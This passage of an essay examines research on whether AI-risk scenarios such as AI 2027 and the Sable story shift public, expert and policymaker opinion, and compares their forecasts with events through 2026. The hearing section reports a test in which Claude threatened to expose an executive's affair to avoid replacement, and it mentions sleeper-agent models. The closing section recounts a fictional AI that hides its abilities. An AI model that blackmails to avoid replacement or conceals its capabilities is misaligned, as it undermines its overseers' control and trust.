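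Detail also gave people something to reject. The 14-month wait was the second most common reason participants gave both for the science story working and for it not working. One person who wrote about satellites found the result "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Participants complained about plausibility more often in the satellite experiment, yet their views on policy also changed more there. A reader who scoffs at some of the dates in *AI 2027* may still come away more concerned.

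Ashkinaze and colleagues questioned people immediately after they finished writing, so the effects may have faded later, as those of the climate stories did. They also acknowledge that the program could make an invented risk feel as close as a real one, so feeling closer to a danger isn't a sign that someone understands it better.

### Short stories, arguments and articles about AI

Tabi Ward, Michael Noetel and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that used stories about AI, and reported it in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. They gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia one short story each about a harm such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a dangerous chatbot or AI-designed chemical weapons. Half the stories followed a single victim, and the rest used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. People became more concerned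 after reading any of the stories, but the single-victim stories raised concern more.

The difference was small, with a coefficient of 0.06, and how vivid people found the stories explained almost all of it. A chart caption in the post appears to reverse the vividness result. None of the stories was about losing control of AI. The most compelling one, about a victim of a chemical weapon, was the only one the researchers set in a hypothetical future rather than basing it on a news report. This suggests that an invented danger can move people as much as a real one, though a single story is very weak evidence.

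The researchers note that extinction is a hard subject for this method because it would affect billions of people and hasn't happened to anyone. A writer could still follow one person through it. The researchers avoid claiming that more concern is always better, and mention the television series *Chernobyl* as a drama that may have gone too far.

Plain arguments have had weaker effects than one might expect. In 2024, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* described four informal polls of about 570 Americans. Each person estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of several arguments for worrying about it, then estimated the probability again. In the first poll, a list of counterarguments appeared beneath each argument. Of its 40 respondents, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and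 12 did not change it, even though many of those who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling.

The pollsters then removed the counterarguments, and the average estimate rose instead of falling. In the main poll of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them, and the average increase was about 1.3 percentage points. One of the arguments was a dummy, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People found it more compelling than most of the real arguments, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. Some of the changes in both directions were therefore probably noise. For instance, people changed their answers more often when they answered with a slider, perhaps because they couldn't remember where they had first set it.

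AI Impacts describes the polls as small and scrappy, and 40 people is too few to measure the effect of counterarguments precisely. The change of direction is still relevant to fiction, because if a few objections at the bottom of a page can outweigh an argument, it matters a great deal whether the reader sees any. *AI 2027* and the Sable story both answer objections, but in the boxes and the online supplement, which an absorbed reader is likely to skip.

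The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human activity getting out of control, for example because people build catastrophic tools or everything happens too fast. Arguments about AI as a new species or a hostile agent did less well. The differences are small and the poll was informal, but the results give some encouragement to writers who would rather not use a villain like Sable.

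For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 718 Americans articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half read versions that described the AI in human terms, with phrases such as "how they think", and half read the same articles rewritten without such phrases. The wording made little or no difference to people's views, including their fear of losing control. This suggests that human-sounding verbs alone have little effect, although Barrat and later writers worried that readers would attribute human feelings to the machine. The articles had no plot, so the experiment can't show what happens when the AI is a character with plans.

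Another 97 people read three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward, they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society, and the evidence for this change is very strong. They were also less confident that testing could make AI safe. Their answers about losing control were inconclusive. The researchers asked different questions about testing and loss of control before and after the reading, always in the same order, so the questions themselves may account for some of the change or hide it. The question about society was the same both times, which makes that result easier to trust. Ordinary nonfiction articles can therefore change opinions in a single sitting, as the five headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did.

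### An evening at Harvard

The closest thing to a test of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* took place in March 2026, when Soares spoke about the book at Harvard University. He gave a 13-minute talk and then discussed it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a physics teacher at the university, who raised objections he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey before and after the event.

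The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that nobody much interfered with the companies developing it. People chose from seven probability ranges. Using the middle of each range, the researchers calculated that the average rose from 50.5 percent to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

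| How much people had heard of the arguments before | Number of people | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing.) All the groups had started with similar estimates, so the differences arose during the evening. Newcomers changed their estimates the most, as did people who knew little about science funding in the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have found Kestin's objections more useful, for example that a model trained on human writing might understand human values better. This is mostly guesswork, since only two experts changed their answers.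 The experts may also have heard everything before.

The survey can't show how much of the change came from the arguments. It had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel they ought to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unimpressed. The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same wording.

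The speaker co-wrote the study with Kestin and would have wanted the event to work, though the two of them list most of these limitations themselves. A bigger limitation for judging fiction is that the audience heard a talk and a debate rather than the Sable story. The study found that concern rose modestly among people who chose to spend an hour with one of the book's writers, which leaves open how the story affects someone reading it alone.

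### The film's audience

The Harvard event drew about 180 people. The film of *AI 2027* made by 80,000 Hours had 8.9 million views by December 2025 and later passed 10 million. Its makers had expected between 15,000 and 50,000. By December, viewers had watched it for 1.4 million hours, and about 197,000 of them had subscribed to the channel. A BBC World Service video about the scenario also did unusually well.

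These figures bear on a suggestion by Rahmani and colleagues that a story may persuade its audience hardly any better than an explanation does, but that many more people will choose to watch or read it. On that view, the film's greatest advantage was a plot people wanted to follow. But the film also had expensive-looking photography and a charming presenter, and its makers tested different titles and thumbnails, so the plot alone can't account for its success.

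Most viewers didn't finish the film. On average, people watched 29 percent of it, or between nine and ten minutes. At most 29 percent of the views, about 2.6 million, can have been complete, and the real number must be lower because many people watched only part of the film. In the comments, many people praised it, while others called it alarmist or too speculative, or objected that language models only predict text and could never become superintelligent. But people who comment on a video aren't a representative sample of its viewers.

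The film's makers admit that they don't know whether it changes what anyone does. They have no good data on who watches it, and they want viewers to act on what they learn but aren't sure how. When a reader who works in animal advocacy asked about the project's goal, one of the makers replied that the team hadn't yet settled on a way to measure success and called this its biggest open question.

Part of that question would be fairly cheap to answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues planned for 300 people in each group, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. That is slightly less than the average effect on attitudes in the experiments that Rahmani and colleagues pooled. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 for a task they expected to take an hour, long enough to watch the film and answer some questions. At that rate, paying 300 people to watch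 the film and another 300 to watch something unrelated would cost about $10,000. Paying them all the same amount to return a month later would bring the total to about $20,000, an eighth of the roughly $160,000 the film cost to make.

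## Whether scenarios change experts and officials

A film can reach millions of people without reaching the few who train AI systems or draft laws. A story that does reach them can teach them a new argument, change how likely they think a disaster is, or change what they do at work. One of these effects can occur without the others. A researcher may understand an argument and still think it is wrong. A legislator who has believed the argument for years may want a book mainly to support their case at a hearing.

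### What experts know about the argument

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about a tenth replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers.

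Many of them didn't know the basic ideas behind stories like Sable's, such as *instrumental convergence*, the claim that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, like staying switched on. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract says only 21 percent had heard of it, which overstates their unfamiliarity.) So a story could teach many experts something, even those who build AI for a living.

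Experts who knew the ideas also tended to worry more. Field asked experts how well they knew the term *scalable oversight*, which means methods for supervising AIs that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

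If Field is right, a clear explanation might be enough to persuade many sceptics. But the link may run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and safety researchers know their own field's vocabulary. The link is also fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. The most concerned experts also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others. A sceptic could use that to argue, about as well as Field does, that worry comes from ignorance of engineering.

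Field also ran a small experiment in which he randomly gave each expert one of four short readings and asked, before and after, how much they agreed with nine statements. One reading came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose because it gives a vivid, emotional scenario set in the near future. The others were a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy; and a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose a little after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the scenario raised it no more than the magazine article did. Experts found Russell's piece the most convincing.

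The experiment was too small to show that scenarios don't work on experts. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups of that size, a simple comparison of answers after the reading would reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.85 standard deviations. That is three times the average effect of stories on attitudes in research on film and television. Asking the same people beforehand makes smaller differences detectable, but not three times smaller.

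The experts' comments suggest what put them off. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another said that anyone with a scientific brain knows not to extrapolate from a graph. Field also mentions about a hundred interviews by the researcher Vael Gates in 2022, which found that machine learning researchers prefer technical material by other machine learning researchers to anything philosophical. By that standard, *AI 2027*, with its supporting forecasts, is more likely to persuade these researchers than a story that follows a fictional AI's thoughts.

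Experts can want something done about a risk without giving a high estimate of it. In Field's survey, 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, yet 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them must have agreed with both statements.

### Eight weeks of argument

A much more thorough attempt to change expert minds took place in April and May 2023, before either work existed. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. The only other main criterion was that they were good at thinking about the future or knew the subject. Eleven were sceptics: nine superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and two specialists. The other eleven were concerned specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy,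 which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity wouldn't recover for at least a million years.

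| Group | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Many of the participants who changed their estimates said the arguments were not the reason. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

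Each group could summarise the other's case well, but both kept their estimates. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, so scenarios, which consist of many steps, are less likely to persuade them.

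The institute asked participants to look for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates. One of the best was whether independent tests would find that AIs could survive and spread on their own. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical pair's disagreement by about a twentieth, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. A fictional discovery about what AI can do shouldn't be expected to narrow it more than a real one would.

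*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes perhaps six or seven hours to read, less than a tenth of the time the median sceptic spent on the project. It is very unlikely to bring someone who knows the arguments and gives them a 0.1 percent chance anywhere near its authors' view. None of the ten self-described experts at the Harvard event raised their estimates, which is consistent with this. But the institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, and many of a book's readers have no settled view. Field's respondents who had never heard of instrumental convergence are probably easier to persuade than a superforecaster who has spent two months rejecting it.

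A dated scenario may also address something that sceptics and the concerned group disagree about. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, the sceptics' median estimate was 30 percent and the concerned group's was 40 percent. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI would far surpass people and how bad the result would be. *AI 2027* is mostly an argument about speed, so it addresses the first of these questions, though sceptics may not accept its answer.

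Despite their low estimates, several sceptics considered even a 1 percent risk alarmingly high, and one thought governments should respond to a 1 percent chance of most people dying in the same way as to a 25 percent chance. Persuading that participant to support regulation wouldn't require changing their estimate.

### The Harry Potter recruits

Alexander's *Book Review* makes the boldest claim about fiction's effect on AI experts. It concerns Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction with hardly any AI in it, about a boy who applies scientific reasoning to magic. Alexander recalls that he and many others gently suggested that writing it was a poor use of time for almost the only person working full-time on AI risk. He now thinks they were completely wrong. He writes that hundreds of thousands of people read it and that it won over a substantial share of the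 world's cleverest science students. He still meets students at MIT who publicly credit an adviser for their work on AI safety but privately admit that it was the fan fiction. He values the labour it brought in at "a few billion dollars", based on the salaries that AI companies offer their most sought-after researchers.

This evidence is anecdotal, the billions are partly a joke, and Alexander gives no figures for how many researchers came to the field this way. He is a famous blogger in the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, so the students who seek him out are unusually likely to have read the story. He wouldn't meet the readers who enjoyed it and went into other work. A survey of safety researchers could cover what first interested them in the subject and whether they think they would have found it anyway. Field's survey covered what its respondents knew and believed, but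 not how they came to know or believe it.

Still, the claim is plausible, and a choice of career is a bigger change than a shift of a few points in a probability estimate. But if Alexander is right, the story worked by giving readers a taste for a certain way of thinking and an interest in its author, whose essays on AI were easy to find, rather than by making a disaster vivid. That process takes years and depends on readers who like following arguments, so we can infer little from it about whether the Sable story would have the same effect on a busy official.

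### What Vance did with *AI 2027*

The best-known official reader of *AI 2027* is JD Vance, the American vice president. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him in Rome in May 2025 for *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), mostly about immigration and trade, and asked about AI near the end. Vance was optimistic about jobs, saying that cash machines hadn't put bank tellers out of work and that truck drivers might get more sleep. He was much more worried about teenagers who prefer chatbots to people, a world without cybersecurity, and AI disrupting communications in space. He then added that he had "read the paper of the guy that you had on", meaning *AI 2027*.

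Vance didn't give its title, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*, because Douthat had interviewed Kokotajlo the week before, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and that if America paused and China didn't, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI. He said he hoped the new pope would provide the moral leadership that the American government could not.

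SE Gyges, the critic who quotes this exchange, considers it proof that the scenario failed. He argues that if it was meant to make people like Vance take a pause seriously, it instead left them thinking of a pause as a way to lose an arms race, and that policymakers who think so will always reject one. A reader who disagreed thought it remarkable that a vice president would discuss a pause at all, since Vance could simply have dismissed the idea. The reader also pointed out that Washington had been worrying about China for a decade before *AI 2027*.

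Vance's answer is too short to support either reading. Douthat, not Vance, brought up the pause. But Douthat had asked whether the government was *capable* of pausing, and "I don't know" is a reasonable reply to that. The worry about China also drives the plot of *AI 2027*, and Vance may have picked it up from the scenario or held it already. In February 2025, two months before the scenario was published, he had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

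Vance had encountered the argument, but the interview doesn't show what he concluded from it. None of the dangers he listed involved an AI with aims of its own. In September 2026 he was still more troubled by people treating AI as a person. He told a Christian podcaster that there was "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some uses of the technology, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). This remark seems similar to the worry about lonely teenagers he had expressed in Rome, and he could have made it without having read about OpenBrain.

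Kokotajlo doesn't seem to expect officials to take his advice. When his team published its plan for a slowdown in July 2026, he told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right thing "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

Officials who pay attention to a scenario can also turn against it. Marcus reports in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, was annoyed after Kokotajlo pushed back his expected date for AGI. In his telling, Krishnan felt misled. Marcus clearly enjoyed this, but a scenario with a year in its title does run that risk. The team had always given a range of dates, but an official who remembered only the title would think they had abandoned a firm prediction.

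### *The Matrix* goes to Congress

At a hearing on AI on 25 June 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, played a clip from *The Matrix*. He told his colleagues that they had just seen "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control" (transcript, House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). He called this a form of AGI and said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require such systems to share human values and obey the laws that apply to people.

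In Zvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford notes that Krishnamoorthi meant the clip literally, as something that could happen. Yudkowsky had complained about this use of the film in 2007. But the clip probably didn't persuade Krishnamoorthi of anything, because he already had a bill in mind and needed something to illustrate it. He also moved within a sentence from machines that nobody controls to China, which he said was trying to dominate AGI and would use it to suppress Americans. These are different dangers, and a film about uncontrolled machines is an odd argument about China.

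Later in the hearing, members who showed no films asked the most informed questions. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether any country, including the United States, could lose control in a way that produced an independent AI the whole world would have to deal with. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, asked about AIs that do their own research and development. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, replied that an AI able to build its own successors was the "very clear red line". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said you wouldn't want the next AI to be designed by one that occasionally tries to blackmail you.

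This is close to the plot of *AI 2027*, in which Agent-4 designs Agent-5. But nobody at the hearing mentioned the scenario, and the members had other sources, so the resemblance doesn't show that it had reached Congress. Clark testified that extremely powerful AI could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. In his newsletter, he had described a test in which Claude, when faced with replacement, threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, had read about the test there and asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because companies do this research and publish it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for months and then change. Clark said that such "sleeper agents" were possible and very hard to find, and Dunn said he wasn't sure he felt much better.

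The test was also partly fictional, since Anthropic had made up the company, the executive and the affair. But the model's response was real, and researchers could repeat the test on other companies' models, which behaved similarly. That makes the test far better evidence than an invented scene, and the members seem to have treated it that way.

Being frightened didn't make them want to slow down, either. Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, said that what the committee had heard had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, and he concluded that America had to win.

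By April 2026 the fear was more general. At a House roundtable, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race meant that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an account on Rep. Dave Min's website. Many of the members were worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected customers because it seemed to be good at breaking into computer systems. The account mentions neither *AI 2027* nor the Sable story. Its only reference to science fiction is a positive one from Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, who said a company's automated factories were the closest thing to *Star Trek* he had ever seen.

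In September 2026 Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Yudkowsky and Soares had demanded something very similar a year earlier, but Sanders cited the people building AI, who, he said, "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". Common Dreams reports that he was responding to a statement by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic. The resignation also "jolted awake" other lawmakers, as Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026), while senators from both parties were preparing a more modest safety bill. An insider who gives up a job at a leading company is a more convincing witness than any invented researcher at Galvanic.

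Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, held up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a congressional hearing, recommended it, and complained that AI companies weren't really focused on the issue it raised. This is poor evidence that the book changed his mind, because he had warned about superhuman AI in a speech in 2007. The book did give him something to point to, which is a real if small effect on his actions rather than his beliefs.

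Former officials have praised the book too. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page of its online supplement, quotes some of them, including Fiona Hill, who served on the White House National Security Council and calls the book "a serious book in every respect". Such endorsements probably help a book reach people still in office. They don't show that the book changed Hill's mind, and publishers don't print replies from people who were unimpressed.

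### *WarGames* and *The Day After*

Nuclear weapons provide a clearer case of a story reaching the top of a government. In *WarGames*, which opened in June 1983, a teenager breaks into a military computer, thinks he has found a game, and nearly starts a world war. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the weekend it opened. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan described the plot a few days later to his advisers and a group of legislators at a White House meeting about missiles. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought.

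In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. Historians can trace the steps from his seeing *WarGames*, to the question he asked the Pentagon, to its answer, to the directive, which is about as good as this sort of evidence gets. But the argument was older than the film. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had been warning about the same weakness since 1967, with much less success, and the screenwriters had consulted him. The film brought his argument to Reagan, who could make the Pentagon answer it.

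Reagan's directive dealt with break-ins, not with the film's other danger, a computer that takes over the nuclear arsenal and won't stop playing. Vessey's staff could investigate break-ins in a week because the computers already existed. Nobody could have given Reagan a similar answer about a superintelligence. An official who finishes the Sable story and asks whether it could really happen will get different answers from different experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's 22 participants couldn't settle the question in eight weeks.

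The effect of *The Day After* is harder to judge. The television film shows a nuclear attack on Kansas and its aftermath, and about 100 million Americans watched it on 20 November 1983. Reagan had seen it in October. In his diary he wrote that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". He concluded that America must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. Campaigners against nuclear weapons could agree only with the aim of preventing nuclear war. Within days of the broadcast, new American missiles began arriving in West Germany, as planned.

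Four years later Reagan signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles, including those ones. People often give the film some of the credit, and it may deserve a little, but nobody can work out how much because there were so many other causes. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and in March 1983, before he saw either film, he had called for a defence that would make them obsolete. In September of that year the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner. That autumn he also sat through a briefing on America's own plans for nuclear war, which he later compared to the film. In 1985 a Soviet leader who wanted a deal came to power.

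The public's reaction was easier to measure, and it surprised people. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University polled Americans by telephone before and after the broadcast and found very little change in opinion on nuclear policy. Some other studies found that the film made nuclear war more prominent in viewers' minds, but that is different from changing what they wanted the government to do. Several things may explain the small change in opinion. Most Americans already thought that a nuclear war would be terrible. Weeks of publicity had told them what was in the film, so some may have reacted before the first poll. The network also interviewed Secretary of State George Shultz, who defended the government's policy, as soon as the film ended, so the later polls measured the combined effect of the film and the interview.

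*The Day After* drew a huge audience but barely moved the polls, and it depressed Reagan, who went ahead with his missiles anyway. Judging the film by its audience would overestimate its influence, while looking only at the polls could miss an effect on Reagan. The influence of *AI 2027* is also hard to judge, and more so because the people involved are still in office and have reasons to choose which influences they mention. An official may cite a scenario that changed nothing, or keep quiet about one that did because it sounds like science fiction. To show that *AI 2027* had changed policy, a historian would need a record like the one for *WarGames*, showing that Vance asked a question after reading the scenario, what answer he got, and what order followed.

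## How the scenarios compare with what has happened since

*AI 2027* gives dates and figures, so its accuracy is easier to check than its influence. By December 2026, though, readers can check only its first twenty months, which are also its least speculative. The theft of Agent-2, the leaked memo and the committee's vote all fall in 2027, after the point where the team warned that its story became much less certain. The Sable story has no dates, so it has to be compared event by event.

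### The team grades its own story

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project scored fifteen numerical predictions by pace. A prediction that came true on schedule scores 1, and one where progress was half as fast as predicted scores 0.5. For example, in the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, rises from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best real score rose only to 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

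The team averaged the results by category, which put real-world progress at 58 to 66 percent of the story's pace, and settled on 65 percent. Averaging the fifteen predictions individually would have given 75 percent, but the team rejected that figure because seven of them were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the story again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and got 70 to 90 percent. The team had also changed which predictions it counted, so the new figure doesn't show that events had sped up. It dropped its predictions of programming scores, which had been far off, and some predictions about computing power that had been more accurate. The table uses results from both gradings.

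| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In mid-2026 the best Chinese models are about six months behind OpenBrain's | They were about seven months behind the American leader | Met |
| The leading company's revenue reaches a rate of $18 billion a year in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion | Slightly early |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much in October 2025 | Late |
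| In late 2025 OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind | The top American companies were within about two months of one another | Wrong |
| China brings its AI projects together in mid-2026 | The team knew of no sign of this by August 2026 | Wrong so far |
| By mid-2026 OpenBrain is secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees | OpenAI and Anthropic were not secure against current AI agents | Probably wrong |

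The AI Futures Project considers its prediction about public attention its biggest error. The survey it had chosen showed no rise in how much AI mattered to people. The team said that AI does seem to get far more attention than a year earlier, and wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey. That is probably true, but people who grade their own predictions are quicker to find fault with measures that show they were wrong.

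A single figure for pace also makes every wrong prediction look like a delay. The team writes a detailed story, waits, and decides whether events are roughly following it or going somewhere else. It calculates a speed only if they are following it, and the decision itself isn't expressed as a number. If rivals are two months behind instead of nine, that changes the plot rather than delaying it, because a company with almost no lead has no time to spend on caution.

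A reader of the February grading raised another difference, which the team hadn't commented on. In the story, OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself for months, whereas companies in early 2026 seemed to be selling theirs after about a month. The story may yet prove more accurate on this point than it looked in February, because the main model in that July's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, was an internal one.

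### Later, then sooner

Lifland told AXRP that when the team began writing, the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast. The team's forecasts moved later during 2025. Their main milestone was the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Around New Year, Kokotajlo gave even odds that it would arrive by late 2029, and Lifland by early 2032.

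In April, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the two men brought those dates forward to mid-2028 and mid-2030, partly because the length of the coding tasks that AIs could complete was doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo had also assumed that an automated coder would need to handle tasks that take a person three years, and he cut this to one year because a new Claude model had impressed him.

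By August, according to Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. They now estimated the date in three ways, from the length of coding tasks, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from AI companies' revenue. All three gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he took as a reason to be more confident. In a footnote, the team admitted that it might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views.

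Three months later, an outside estimate surprised everyone on the team. METR judged that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it historically had, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this to an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, five months ahead of the story. In August, even using the most aggressive version of its model, the team had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent. Unless METR is wrong, the agreement between the three methods had been a poor sign of accuracy. The team looked for the fault in its model but reached no strong conclusion.

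Every forecaster in the update now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human research team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their extrapolations put the AI researcher's arrival between February 2027 and mid-2028. They got the earliest date by keeping only the simulated histories from their old model that matched METR's figure.

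Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. That assumption makes sense for people urging companies to slow down, but it also means that a serious pause in 2027 would leave the forecasts untested.

The estimate is uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. In the August grading, AI's contribution to research was the measure furthest behind the story. One of the graders explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that a low score of this kind came mostly from the team having lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping to begin with. By November, a closely related measure was months ahead. Research may really have sped up over the summer, but such a large swing suggests nobody can yet measure well how much AI speeds up research.

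The economics blogger Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but later grew less comfortable with them. His *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) argues that the findings concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually accept that AI may get very good at AI research, but doubt that it will then quickly master everything else, because other fields need data that companies can't easily collect. METR's report doesn't address that question, so it gives these people no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli also thinks that extra computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration, in which case AI contributed less to it.

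He is right about the missing link, which matters a good deal to *AI 2027* because its plot goes from automated research to superintelligence in a few months. So far, the story seems to have overestimated the pace of AI progress in 2025 and, if METR is right, slightly underestimated it for late 2026. Its account of later events has not yet been tested.

### The proof that Sable kept to itself

In the Sable story, the AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis but doesn't, because a proof would attract attention. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had found with Claude.

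He released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written programs checked the result, so accepting the proof doesn't require trusting Claude. A day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified it as correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

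Sable needed less than sixteen hours and no help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge worked with Claude for months and kept guiding it. As far as is known, only people held anything back. Alpöge mentioned a constraint on the timing of the announcement that he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership.

Yudkowsky and Soares deserve some credit for their choice of problem. When their book came out, a proof by AI within fourteen months would have seemed fanciful to most mathematicians. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) notes that Terence Tao, one of the best living mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10 percent chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year.

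The AI in the story also has secret aims and a reason to hide its mathematical ability, but there was no sign of either when that ability appeared in November. Anyone who assumed that an AI this good at mathematics would already be plotting should now be less sure. The evidence is one-sided, though, because nobody would have reported a proof that an AI successfully hid.

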